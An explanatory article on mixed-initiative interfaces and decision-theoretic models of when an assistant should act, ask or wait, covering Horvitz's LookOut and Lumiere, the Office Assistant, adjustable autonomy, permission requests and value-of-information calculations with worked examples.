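# Mixed-initiative interaction and decision-theoretic models of when an agent should ask

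## What mixed initiative and adjustable autonomy mean

In mixed-initiative interaction, either a person or a computer system may take the next step in a task they share. In adjustable autonomy, an agent (a program or robot that acts on somebody's behalf) changes which decisions it makes itself and which it hands to others as it works. Both ideas address situations where a system could do something useful for a person but is unsure whether the person wants it, and would have to interrupt them to find out. Much of the work on this problem uses decision theory, the mathematics of choosing between options whose outcomes are uncertain.

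A user opens an email from a colleague that ends with a line about catching up next week, maybe over lunch. The user may want a lunch in the calendar, or may read the line as politeness. An assistant in the email program has four options. It can act, by opening next week's calendar and filling in a draft appointment, or ask whether the user wants one. It can also wait to offer until the user has finished reading or a second message settles the matter, or do nothing and leave the user to open the calendar by hand. Waiting and doing nothing look the same on the screen for a while, but an assistant that waits still has a choice to make, and the colleague may fill the free lunch slot in the meantime. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a working program of this kind that estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something and chose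 its behaviour accordingly.

### From tutoring dialogues to a dispute about control

*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) traces the first known use of the term "mixed initiative" to Jaime Carbonell's 1970 work on teaching by computer. Conventional teaching programs of the time stored "frames", which were passages of text, questions and expected answers that a teacher had typed in beforehand. The program asked the questions and the student answered them. Carbonell proposed replacing the frames with a network of facts, concepts and procedures, which a program could use to generate its own questions and search when the student asked one. Both the program and the student could then ask questions, and initiative in this first sense meant who gets to ask next.

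In 2007, Horvitz's *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* extended the term to any problem-solving in which people and machines interleave their contributions, though its example was still a dialogue, in which a booking system asks for the destination and the traveller breaks in to add a side trip. James Allen's definition, which Jiang and Arkin quote, adds that the parties negotiate their roles as they work rather than fixing them in advance. Jiang and Arkin found no consensus among the definitions and offered a stricter one for robots, under which an initiative is mixed only if each side has the authority to seize it from the other. They argue that many robots described as mixed-initiative fail this test because only the human can seize control.

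In the 1990s the argument moved from who speaks to who does the work. One side favored direct manipulation, a term that Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse it. The other favored interface agents, programs that watch what a user does and then make suggestions or act unprompted. Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) sets out both cases.

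Shneiderman emphasized responsibility. He argued that people take responsibility for what they do with a computer when they understand the display, feel in control and can predict what the system will do. He also doubted that agents could match the human eye. His laboratory had plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The plot showed odd lines that his team first took for a bug, but the cases on those lines all came from the same drug raids. He said nobody would have thought to program an agent to look for that.

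Maes answered that Shneiderman was describing trained users with well-organised data. She said that most people now faced the web, which changed constantly and had no structure to plot, and that they had more tasks than they could attend to. Once people have too much to do, she argued, they have to delegate. One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods for its owner, who might tell it to ask 12 dollars for a CD, accept no less than 9, and take up to two months to sell it. She did not mind giving up control over the details, as she did with a car mechanic, provided the result was satisfactory.

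Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary and said that users must never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point, that adaptive algorithms might do good beneath the interface as long as they did not interfere with the user's ability to predict its behaviour. Neither gave a rule for deciding whether an agent should step in for a particular user and a particular email. Marti Hearst, introducing the 1999 essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, suggested that mixed initiative might be a more productive frame than the choice between automation and control.

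Horvitz also argued that the agents of the day guessed badly at users' goals, took too little account of the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and acted at poor moments. He proposed treating each possible intervention as a separate decision under uncertainty, and keeping a direct way for the user to start or stop the service. This fits Maes's case for delegation well but only partly answers Shneiderman's objection, because a program whose behaviour depends on a probability the user cannot see is harder to predict than a menu.

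### Who should hold a decision

Work on adjustable autonomy began with machines that nobody could supervise all the time. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998), in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, worked on the problem at two NASA centres. A radio signal takes up to 40 minutes to go from Mars to Earth and back, too long for anyone on Earth to steer a rover over a lengthy mission. An astronaut on Mars could steer it, but astronauts have little time to spare. A draft schedule for a 600-day stay gave each astronaut one hour a day for all monitoring, inspection, calibration, maintenance and repair. By contrast, monitoring a space shuttle flight at the time kept dozens of people busy around the clock.

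Full autonomy was also impractical, because a rover of that time could not carry out an order to go and find interesting rocks for ten days. Dorais and colleagues thought it simpler to build a machine that can call on a human than one that copes with every situation alone. They therefore wanted a person, another system or the machine itself to be able to change the level of autonomy during operation. "Level" covered several separate things: how complex a command the machine accepts, how many of its subsystems it runs, when it may override the operator, and how long it operates unattended. An astronaut might take over the camera and leave the driving to the rover. Or the astronaut might drive while the rover's software prevents mistakes that would drain the batteries.

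David Kortenkamp, one of the NASA group, had also applied the term "mixed initiative" to human-robot teams in 1997, so the two lines of research were never fully separate. But researchers on mixed initiative mostly studied whether a system should step into a task that a person was already doing, while those on adjustable autonomy mostly studied whether a system already at work should hand over a decision.

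The second question, whether and when control over a decision should pass from one party to another, became harder when several agents and people depended on one another. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe call it arguably the fundamental research problem of the field. Some earlier systems handed a decision to the user when expected utility favoured it, as Horvitz proposed. Others did so when the agent was very uncertain, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when the agent lacked the ability to decide. Scerri and colleagues objected that all these systems were designed for one agent and one user. In a team, other people have to wait while the user thinks, and the user may never reply. An agent that hands over a decision by email may not know whether anyone has read the message. The researchers met these difficulties in the Electric Elves, software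 assistants for a research group's meetings and meals.

### The basic concepts, with small numbers

All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely something is. The most important one here is the goal probability, which is the agent's estimate of how likely it is, given the evidence, that the user wants a particular service. Horvitz writes it as p(G|E), where G is the goal and E is the evidence, here the text of the email. Suppose the goal probability for the lunch message is 0.3.

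A utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for the user. Horvitz uses a scale from 0 to 1. A draft appointment might rate 1.0 if the user wanted it and 0.2 if they didn't.

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For opening the calendar, that is 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The agent calculates the same sum for asking and for doing nothing, then takes whichever option scores highest.

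Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the assistant assigns each of a hundred emails a 0.3 probability that the user wants an appointment, the user should want one for about thirty of them. If the true number is sixty, the assistant is badly calibrated and miscalculates the expected utility of opening the calendar, which is actually 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. An expected-utility rule can't detect this error because it takes the probability as given.

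An agent waiting for a reply faces a series of choices, which researchers often model as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of states, actions, chances and rewards from which one can compute the best action in every state. Suppose an agent has asked its user whether he will make it to a meeting. The agent's own guess is worth 0.4 and the user's answer is worth 1.0. In any five minutes he replies with probability 0.5, and each five minutes of delay subtracts 0.1 for the inconvenience to the other people at the meeting. Waiting once and then guessing is worth 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.6, which is better than guessing now. If there is time to wait twice, the agent can wait again when the first five minutes bring no reply, so 0.6 replaces 0.4 in the calculation and waiting is worth 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.7. Solving an MDP means doing this calculation for every state, often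 by working backwards from the deadline as here. If the user instead replies with probability 0.1 and his answer is still worth 1.0, waiting once is worth 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.36, so the agent should guess at once.

### Two reasons to ask

A clarifying question seeks information about what the user wants. It is worth asking only if some answer would change what the agent does. If the assistant will open next week's calendar whether the colleague meant Tuesday or Thursday, asking which day she meant gains nothing at that point, however uncertain the assistant is. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this principle by simulating how much better the agent would act after the answer and scoring the question accordingly. It also notes that an agent may do best to act directly when it is certain enough, or when the user can easily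 correct it afterwards.

A permission request seeks authority to do something, and an agent may need to make one even when it has no doubt about what the user wants. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios for language-model agents, includes one in which a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent can reasonably read this as allowing it to move a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. It would need to ask permission to delete the image permanently, even though it knows all the facts. Asking which of two files with the same name the user means would instead be a request for a fact.

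Supplying a missing fact does not give an agent permission to act. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a customer who tells the customer-service agent the reason for a cancellation has not yet agreed to it, so the interface displays the exact action and asks for a confirmation that covers it once. Permission can also leave a missing fact unresolved. In Pochampally's test, agents received a plain "yes" to whatever they asked. This resolved 97.5% of simple permission questions but was far less reliable for questions that mixed permission with a missing fact, because "yes" does not identify, for example, which of two files to delete.

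People can also set permissions in advance, regardless of how sure the agent will be. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants sort actions, such as buying an unrequested travel add-on or publishing a post, into those the assistant may do automatically, those it must ask about first, and those it must never do.

A requirement to ask permission is separate from uncertainty about the user's goal. An agent may put the chance that the user would approve of permanently deleting a file at 0.99 and still have to ask. A designer who wants expected utility to produce that behaviour has to lower the utility of deleting without permission, even for the case where the user wants the file gone. If acting without asking has lower utility than asking in both cases, asking has the higher expected utility at every probability. Whether the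 requirement is built into the utilities or set by a rule outside the calculation, better estimates of what the user wants will not remove it.

The two kinds of question are not always easy to separate. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites a principle of agency law, the law on people who act for others, that an agent who should notice that an instruction has conflicting readings ordinarily has no authority to act on it. In that case, doubt about meaning also removes permission. Human judges find the distinction hard too. Three computer-science students labelled the 156 scenarios for Pochampally. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.543 on whether the agent should simply act, but only 0.437 when they also had to say what it should do instead. The exact figures should be read with caution because there were only three annotators, with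 similar backgrounds.

### What an ask-or-act policy has to estimate

To choose well among acting, asking, waiting and doing nothing, the email assistant needs the goal probability and a value for each outcome, including the one in which the user wanted a lunch appointment and the assistant did nothing. It also needs the interruption cost, which is the time and attention a question takes from the user and the annoyance it causes. This cost is higher when the user is deep in other work. The assistant also needs to know how likely the user is to reply, and how soon. Finally, it needs the wait cost, which is what the user or others lose while the decision is delayed. In this example, they might lose the colleague's free lunch slot.

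The two research lines contributed unequally to this list. Horvitz's formulas cover the goal probability and the outcome values, and include the burden of a question in the value of asking, but they have no term for a question that nobody answers. LookOut handled unanswered questions with a time limit, after which the question disappeared from the screen. The limit was longer when the user seemed more likely to want the service. This is adequate for a calendar helper with one user, who can still open the calendar by hand. It is much less adequate when a room full of people is waiting to hear whether the meeting will start. Cases like this led Scerri and colleagues to include the chance of a reply and the harm that delay does to the team.

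## How expected utility chooses between acting, asking and doing nothing

Horvitz built LookOut, a scheduling assistant that ran on top of Microsoft Outlook, to try out his proposal. Its decision rule needs one probability and six utilities. Most later models of when to ask either extend this rule or replace one of its parts.

### From an open email to a draft appointment

Whenever a user opened a message or switched to one already open, LookOut first estimated the goal probability, here the chance that the user would want to look at the calendar or schedule something because of that message. The estimate came from a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Horvitz and his colleagues trained it on about 1,000 messages, half relevant to scheduling and half irrelevant.

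In the patent on the method, *Decision-theoretic approach to harnessing text classification for guiding automated action*, Horvitz (2003) describes giving the classifier phrases to look for, such as "let's meet", and information from the header, as well as single words. The header helps because a message addressed to the user alone is more likely to call for an appointment than one addressed to a large group.

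If the goal probability was low, LookOut did nothing, and the user continued in Outlook by hand. If it was moderate, LookOut asked whether the user wanted to see the calendar or make an appointment. If it was high, LookOut searched the message for a date and time without asking.

For this search, it interpreted dates relative to the date of the message, so "tomorrow" in an email written yesterday meant today. It also had stored meanings for expressions such as "grab lunch" and "later in the week". It then opened the calendar, filled in a draft appointment and showed it to the user, who could correct and save it. Acting therefore committed the user to very little, since a wrong guess usually just opened an unwanted window.

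Many messages, including the lunch email from the opening example, name no definite hour. For these, LookOut opened the calendar at the most fitting day, week or month instead of creating an appointment, and left the user to do the rest. Horvitz preferred a program that does less but does it correctly, because undoing a wrong entry takes the user time. Uncertainty about the date is separate from the goal probability, so LookOut could assign a probability near 1 to the user wanting the calendar and still be unable to determine which day to show.

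LookOut asked its questions in ordinary dialog boxes or, in another mode, through an animated character that spoke and listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away". If the user didn't answer within the time limit, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, so silence had the same result as a "no". The character stayed longer if the microphone picked up a "hmmm".

### The equations and the threshold

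Write p for the goal probability, G for the case in which the user has the goal and ¬G for the case in which they don't. A stands for acting and ¬A for not acting. Then u(A,¬G), for example, is the utility of acting when the user does not want the service. The expected utilities of the three options are:

Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

Not acting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

Asking: p × u(Ask,G) + (1 − p) × u(Ask,¬G)

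Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against p. The agent chooses the option whose line is highest at the current value of p.

Leave asking aside for the moment. The lines for acting and not acting cross at the threshold probability, p*, where the two are equally good. Horvitz explains that one finds it by setting the two expressions equal and solving for p. Collecting the terms in p on one side and those in 1 − p on the other gives

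p* × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p*) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit of acting when the user wants the service. The bracket on the right is the cost of acting when the user doesn't. Solving for p* gives

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

or, in words, the cost divided by the sum of the cost and the benefit. If an unwanted action costs as much as a wanted one gains, the agent should act above 0.5. If it costs three times as much, the agent should act only above 0.75. The formula assumes that both brackets are positive. Where acting does no harm even to a user who didn't want it, and some good to one who did, there is no threshold to compute and the agent should always act.

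The same algebra works for any pair of options. Comparing asking with doing nothing gives the probability at which a question becomes worthwhile, and comparing acting with asking gives the probability at which the agent can act without asking.

### A worked example

The following utilities are invented, and they replace the ones used earlier for the lunch email.

| Option | User wants the appointment | User does not | Expected utility |
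|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.6p |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.2p |

Doing nothing is worth 0.3 to a user who wanted the appointment, because they can still make it by hand, and 0.9 to a user who wanted nothing. The top value, 1, is for making a wanted appointment without asking. Asking is worth 0.1 less than making the appointment to the first user, and 0.2 less than doing nothing to the second.

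If the assistant cannot ask, it should act when the expected utility of acting, p, is greater than that of doing nothing, 0.9 − 0.6p. This is true when p is above 0.5625. If the assistant can ask, the expected utility of asking is 0.7 + 0.2p, which is greater than that of doing nothing when p is above 0.25 and greater than that of acting when p is below 0.875. The assistant should therefore ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.875, act when p is higher, and do nothing when p is lower.

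For the lunch email, which has a goal probability of 0.3, acting is worth 0.3, doing nothing 0.72 and asking 0.76. The assistant should ask, though asking gains only 0.04 over doing nothing. The gain from asking is largest at a goal probability of 0.5625, where the assistant would otherwise be indifferent between acting and doing nothing. Both are worth 0.5625 at that point and asking is worth 0.8125, a gain of 0.25.

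Suppose the user is busy and a question bothers them more, so both values of asking fall by 0.2, to 0.7 and 0.5. The range in which the assistant should ask shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.625. If both values fall by 0.25, the range vanishes, because 0.25 is the most that a question could originally gain. All three lines then meet at 0.5625, and asking is never better than the best alternative.

In this calculation, the assistant acts more readily for a busy user, at a probability of 0.625 instead of 0.875. This seemingly odd result arises because the calculation lowers the value of asking but leaves the value of an unwanted action unchanged. Horvitz observes that an unwanted action also does more damage when someone is deep in another task. If its value also falls by 0.2, from 0 to −0.2, the assistant should act only above 0.7. Utilities can be negative because the thresholds depend only on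 the differences between them. Adjusting one utility for context but not the others can easily push a threshold the wrong way.

### Why a threshold set by hand implies utilities

Few users could rate the utility of an unwanted calendar window on a scale from 0 to 1. LookOut came with default utilities that users could change, but it also let them set the two thresholds directly instead. Horvitz remarks that such thresholds imply an underlying model of expected utility, even if no one has written it down.

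In the patent's examples, a cautious user wants no automatic action below a probability of 90%, while a user who has come to trust the program and is tired of confirming its suggestions sets the threshold at 70%. If ten emails each have a goal probability of 0.9 and the program acts on all of them without asking, it will, on average, spare the user nine needless questions and open one unwanted calendar. A user who sets the threshold at 0.9 therefore considers one unwanted action as bad as nine needless questions. At 0.7, three unwanted actions are as bad as seven needless questions, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. The running example has a ratio of 7 to 1, which gives its threshold of 0.875.

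A threshold fixes only this ratio, so many different sets of utilities lead to the same behaviour. A designer who is unsure of the exact values may still get the threshold roughly right. Users can also check a setting by looking at the ratio it implies. Someone who chose 0.9 because it sounded prudent may realise, after seeing this trade-off, that they would rather accept an occasional unwanted window.

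Thresholds set by hand do not adjust when circumstances change. If the user in the example had set 0.25 and 0.875 by hand and then became busy, the assistant would still ask at a goal probability of 0.3, where a question now does more harm than good. A program that stores utilities can recompute its thresholds if it detects the change.

### The design principles behind the rule

Horvitz's paper opens with twelve principles for combining automated services with direct manipulation, several of which describe the decision rule. A system should account for its uncertainty about the user's goals when it weighs the benefits and drawbacks of acting. It should ask when the answer would resolve an important uncertainty, while considering that the question might bother the user needlessly. It should also consider the user's attention when it times a service. LookOut did this with a separate model of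 how long people spend reading a message before they are ready for an offer of help.

Other principles concern the utilities, which the formula takes as given but a designer can change. One principle is to provide easy ways to start and stop a service by hand. LookOut always kept an icon on the screen, so users could get the service with a click when the program had failed to detect that they wanted it. If this raises the value of doing nothing for a user who wants the appointment from 0.3 to 0.6, the threshold for acting when asking is not an option rises from 0.5625 to about 0.69. The program should therefore hold back more when a service is easier to start by hand.

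Horvitz also recommends making wrong guesses less disruptive, for instance by letting offers expire and by accepting natural ways of refusing them. This lowers the threshold. If an unwanted action has a utility of 0.3 instead of 0 because it is easy to dismiss, the threshold falls to about 0.46. Horvitz notes that a larger screen can also lower the threshold, because an unwanted window covers less of what the user was looking at.

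Two of the principles make a wrong guess less harmful. One is to do less when uncertain, which is why the program showed the week view. The other is to let users refine a result, so a user who gets a draft with the wrong hour can correct just the hour. The remaining principles are that the automation should be worth having and that the program should behave politely, remember recent exchanges and keep learning.

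LookOut learned from what users did after reading a message. If the user opened the calendar within a set time, the program stored the message as another example of one relevant to scheduling. An assistant that learns only from users' reactions to its offers can learn which offers were unwelcome, but it can't detect when it should have offered help and didn't. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this problem selective feedback in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that offer help unprompted. LookOut partly avoided it, because it could detect a missed offer at least when the user went on to open the calendar by hand.

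LookOut had a manual mode for users who did not yet trust it. In this mode it never acted unprompted, but it could put a red check mark on its icon whenever it would otherwise have acted. This partly meets Shneiderman's demand that people be able to predict what a system will do, because users could compare the check marks with what they wanted before letting LookOut act on its own.

### Where the rule falls short

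The rule covers only one goal. A person reading the lunch email might want to schedule the lunch, reply to the colleague or look for a restaurant, but LookOut's equations group everything other than scheduling together as ¬G. The rule extends easily to more actions that serve the same goal. Tang and colleagues prove that, with any number of actions, the best one at each probability is the one with the highest line, and that the choice can change only where the two highest lines cross. Some actions are never chosen because their lines are never the highest.

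Suppose the running example has a fourth option, LookOut's week view. It is worth 0.8 to a user who wants the appointment and 0.4 to one who doesn't, since a calendar page is less intrusive than a filled-in draft. With the original values for asking, the week view is never the best choice. With the busy user's values, it is the best choice when the probability that the user wants the appointment is between 0.5 and about 0.67, and asking is never the best choice. A program that compared only acting, asking and doing nothing would have asked a busy user a question when opening the week view was better for them.

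The 1999 equations also assume that every question gets a prompt and truthful answer. In the example, a user who wants the appointment says yes and gets it, so asking is worth 1 minus 0.1 for the bother, or 0.9. Suppose instead that users ignore half of all questions, that an ignored question bothers them as much as an answered one, and that the program then withdraws, as LookOut did. Users who want the appointment now get 0.9 half the time and 0.2 the other half, so asking is worth 0.55 to them. The range of probabilities in which the assistant should ask shrinks from 0.25–0.875 to about 0.44–0.61. A designer could put 0.55 into the equations by hand, but nothing in them indicates the need to. Answers can also be wrong, which further lowers the value of asking.

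The equations also leave out the option of waiting. They give doing nothing a fixed value, as though the program would have no later chance to help, although LookOut reconsidered as the user opened and closed messages. In Tang and colleagues' model, the value of doing nothing includes the option to watch a little longer and step in later. This makes doing nothing worth more than under the 1999 rule whenever new evidence is likely to arrive soon and the delay would do little harm.

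Tang and colleagues also warn that a fixed threshold on the probability of need will not in general be optimal. Two emails may have the same goal probability, but the assistant may have a good draft for one and a poor draft for the other. Horvitz's formula can handle this only if the system estimates the quality of its own work each time, since a poor draft lowers u(A,G) and so raises the threshold.

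A single probability can also obscure why an assistant is uncertain. *Vision* (2026) argues that assistants may need to respond differently to the same predicted preference depending on the source of the uncertainty. In its example, a home assistant adjusts the lights unprompted when it has repeatedly seen what the user prefers in a given situation, but only suggests the change when the situation is new. Suppose the assistant puts the probability at 0.7 in both cases. In the familiar situation, the user's preference simply varies from evening to evening, so an answer tonight would do little to help predict tomorrow's preference. In the new situation, an answer could tell the assistant what the user prefers on many later evenings. The 1999 rule values a question only for the decision at hand, so it undervalues questions whose answers would also help with later decisions.

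The expected utility calculation also leaves out permission. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) builds on mixed-initiative work in its treatment of timing, but says that authority and consent were not the main focus of that work. LookOut had little need for either because it only produced drafts. For agents that can spend money or delete files, Tang and colleagues remove any action the user has not authorised before comparing the rest.

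Horvitz's paper doesn't show how well the rule worked in practice. He reports data from several users on the timing of offers, but no trial in which people used LookOut alongside a version with a simpler policy, and no count of how often its choices were right. The argument for the rule is therefore mathematical. If the probability and the utilities are correct and the list of options is complete, no other choice has a higher expected utility. This argument is strong, but its premises are weak because a real assistant has trouble getting exactly these inputs.

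*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model assistant that offers help only when the probability that the user will accept exceeds a threshold derived from the costs of a false alarm and of a missed opportunity. When help is certainly needed, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs, which has the same form as Horvitz's p*. On recorded streams of coding, writing and everyday computer use, 23% of the full system's offers were unwanted, against 50% for an earlier assistant built for the same test. But the system also had newly trained estimates and an extra round of reasoning for close calls, so the improvement can't be credited to the threshold alone.

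When Fu and colleagues tested thresholds without the rest of the system, a cut-off of 0.5 did much better than one derived from costs. The 0.5 cut-off caught 92% of the moments when help was wanted, compared with 39% for the cost-derived one, and a smaller share of its offers were unwanted. They connect the result with uncalibrated probabilities, which can make a threshold derived from costs do worse than a simple fixed one.

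### Lumiere and the Office Assistant

*The Lumiere Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a Microsoft research prototype, begun in 1993, that monitored how people used Excel and used probabilistic inference to estimate what they needed help with. Parts of it went into the Office Assistant, the animated helper that shipped with Microsoft Office in January 1997 and whose best-known character was a paper clip called Clippy.

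Lumiere estimated the probability of each of about 40 problems that an Excel user might have, from signs such as searching through several menus and then pausing. It also estimated the probability that the user would like help at that moment, and offered help unprompted only when that probability exceeded a threshold set by the user. *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz's own account of the work, describes a slider he called a volume control, which appeared with every offer and ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The offer came in a small window that did not interrupt typing. If the user ignored it, the window displayed an apology for the bother and closed. Like LookOut, Lumiere combined a threshold that implies utilities with a design that keeps the disruption from wrong guesses small.

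The Office Assistant kept the probabilistic models for interpreting a user's requests for help and extended them to thousands of possible goals. It left out the record of each user's experience, most of the analysis of how actions combine over time, and the mechanism for deciding when to offer help. Horvitz and colleagues wrote in 1998 that the results of the inference were available only when the user asked for help. The character appeared uninvited because of what Horvitz calls a "relatively simple rule-based system" that offered tips. He writes that when his team heard of this plan, they worried it would distract people.

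A few months after the release, Salon (1997) reported that users could turn the Assistant off with some effort, and that Horvitz himself played down its intelligence. Fortune (2016) reported that almost everyone disliked it and that Microsoft disabled it by default in 2001.

If Horvitz's account is right, the Assistant's failure is not evidence against using probability and utility to decide when to interrupt, because the product did not use that method. Horvitz was hardly a neutral witness, but the central fact, that the shipped product left out the probabilistic mechanism for unprompted help, appears in the 1998 paper, three years before Microsoft switched the Assistant off. The team's early worry appears in the project account, which mentions Office 2003 and so was written or revised after the product's reputation had collapsed.

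Lumiere's design might not have pleased people. Before building it, the team ran a study in which human experts acted as the help system, watching a user's screen from another room and typing advice. The experts were usually unsure what the user was trying to do. When they guessed wrong, users often took the advice seriously and started experimenting with the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right and sent more of the same advice. With practice, they learned to advise less often and to begin with "if you are trying to".

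## How much an answer is worth

LookOut's equations include two utilities for asking, which a designer has to supply. An assistant can instead calculate them by considering what it would do after each possible answer. This calculation uses the value of information, which is how much learning the answer is expected to improve the final decision, before subtracting the disutility of asking.

The concept of the value of information dates from around 1960. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two ways of measuring it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) used the expected increase in utility. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) used the highest price the decision-maker should pay for the answer. The two measures are equal if the price is subtracted directly from the utility, as in the examples below.

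### A perfect answer

In the running example, a draft appointment is worth 1 to a user who wants it and 0 to one who doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 0.3 to the first user and 0.9 to the second. If the probability that the user wants the appointment is 0.6, acting has an expected value of 0.60 and doing nothing has an expected value of 0.54, so an assistant that cannot ask should act.

Suppose the user will answer truthfully. After a "yes" the assistant makes the appointment, which is worth 1. After a "no" it does nothing, which is worth 0.9. Before it hears the answer, its expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. It could get 0.60 without asking, so the value of perfect information is 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36. All of the gain comes from the "no" answers, because after a "yes" the assistant does what it would have done anyway.

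The costs of asking are the same as before, 0.1 if the user wants the appointment and 0.2 if not, so the expected cost is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14. This leaves a net gain of 0.22.

LookOut's equations give the same result. At 0.6, Horvitz's line for asking has a value of 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.82, which is 0.22 more than acting. To see why they agree in general, write c(G) for what the question costs a user with the goal and c(¬G) for what it costs a user without it. Then u(Ask,G) = u(A,G) − c(G), because this user says yes and gets the service. Likewise, u(Ask,¬G) = u(¬A,¬G) − c(¬G). Putting these into the equation for asking gives

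Asking: [p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)] − [p × c(G) + (1 − p) × c(¬G)]

The first bracket is the expected utility of deciding with perfect information, and the second is the expected cost of the question. The value of perfect information is the first bracket minus the expected utility of the best option without asking. The height of the asking line above the higher of the other two lines is therefore the value of perfect information minus the expected cost of the question.

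In the example, the value of perfect information is 0.7p when p is below 0.5625 and 0.9 × (1 − p) when it is above. The cost of asking is 0.2 − 0.1p. Value and cost are equal at p = 0.25 and p = 0.875, the two thresholds from the earlier calculation.

### Unreliable answers and answers that change nothing

People sometimes misread questions or click the wrong button. If their answers are right 80% of the time, whether or not they want the appointment, the assistant should treat an answer as evidence and update its probability that they do.

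| Answer | Chance of hearing it | Goal probability afterwards | Best option | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.56 | 0.857 | Act | 0.857 |
| No | 0.44 | 0.273 | Do nothing | 0.736 |

Weighting the two expected utilities by the chance of each answer gives 0.804, so the answer is worth 0.204. Asking lowers utility by 0.14, which leaves a net gain of only 0.064. Because a fifth of the answers are wrong, the answer is worth over two-fifths less than one that is always right. If the answer were right less than about 72% of the time, asking would lower expected utility overall.

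An answer that was right less than about 54% of the time would be worth nothing, because the assistant would act whatever the user said. A "no" would still lower the goal probability, but not below 0.5625, the point where doing nothing becomes better than acting.

A fairly reliable answer can also fail to change the decision when the assistant is already confident. At a goal probability of 0.9, a "no" that is right 80% of the time lowers the probability to 0.69. The assistant should still act, so asking only burdens the user.

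For any decision, the value of information is never negative, and it is zero when no answer would change the assistant's action. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* includes a proof. On average, the updated probabilities equal the probability the assistant started with. In this example, 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.6. If the assistant takes the same action after every answer, its expected utility is therefore the same as if it had never asked. If it changes its action after some answer, that is because the other action is now better. The proof assumes that the assistant's probabilities are right and that asking doesn't alter the options.

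### Why reducing uncertainty is a different aim

Many systems choose questions by how much the answers are expected to reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. It is commonly given in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of one bit, and four have two bits. A question's expected information gain is the average fall in entropy from hearing the answer.

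Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied a measure of information to the design of experiments. He intended it for experiments that aim to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions. An assistant considering whether to open a calendar needs information to reach a decision.

In the earlier case, asking which day the colleague meant gains nothing, because the assistant will open the same week whatever the answer. Suppose four days are equally likely, the goal probability is still 0.6 and the utilities are unchanged. Asking about the day would remove two bits of uncertainty. Asking whether the user wants the calendar would remove only 0.97 bits, but it is worth 0.36. An assistant that maximises information gain would still ask about the day.

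Information gain also doesn't depend on the stakes. If every outcome mattered ten times as much, the value of a perfect answer would rise from 0.36 to 3.6, but the number of bits would stay the same. A rule that the assistant should keep asking until it is, say, 90% sure has the same fault, because the threshold is the same for a lunch as for a medical diagnosis.

### Estimating the value with a language model

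The running example has one question and two possible goals, but a request in ordinary language can have many meanings, and nobody has listed their probabilities. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, used language models to supply those probabilities.

Their agent starts with a set of possible goals and has the model estimate the probability of each. It then considers a few questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no, and has the model predict how a user with each goal would reply. For each possible reply, the model re-estimates the probabilities as if the user had given it. The agent calculates the value of its best action under the new probabilities, averages over the replies, and subtracts the value of acting now and a fixed penalty per question. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise acts.

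Dong and colleagues tested this on three tasks. The first mixed two guessing games, in which the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1 or one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. In the second, the agent saw five of a traveller's past flight choices and predicted the next one. The third was set in an online shop, and the researchers removed details from the customer's request. They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when needed, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold.

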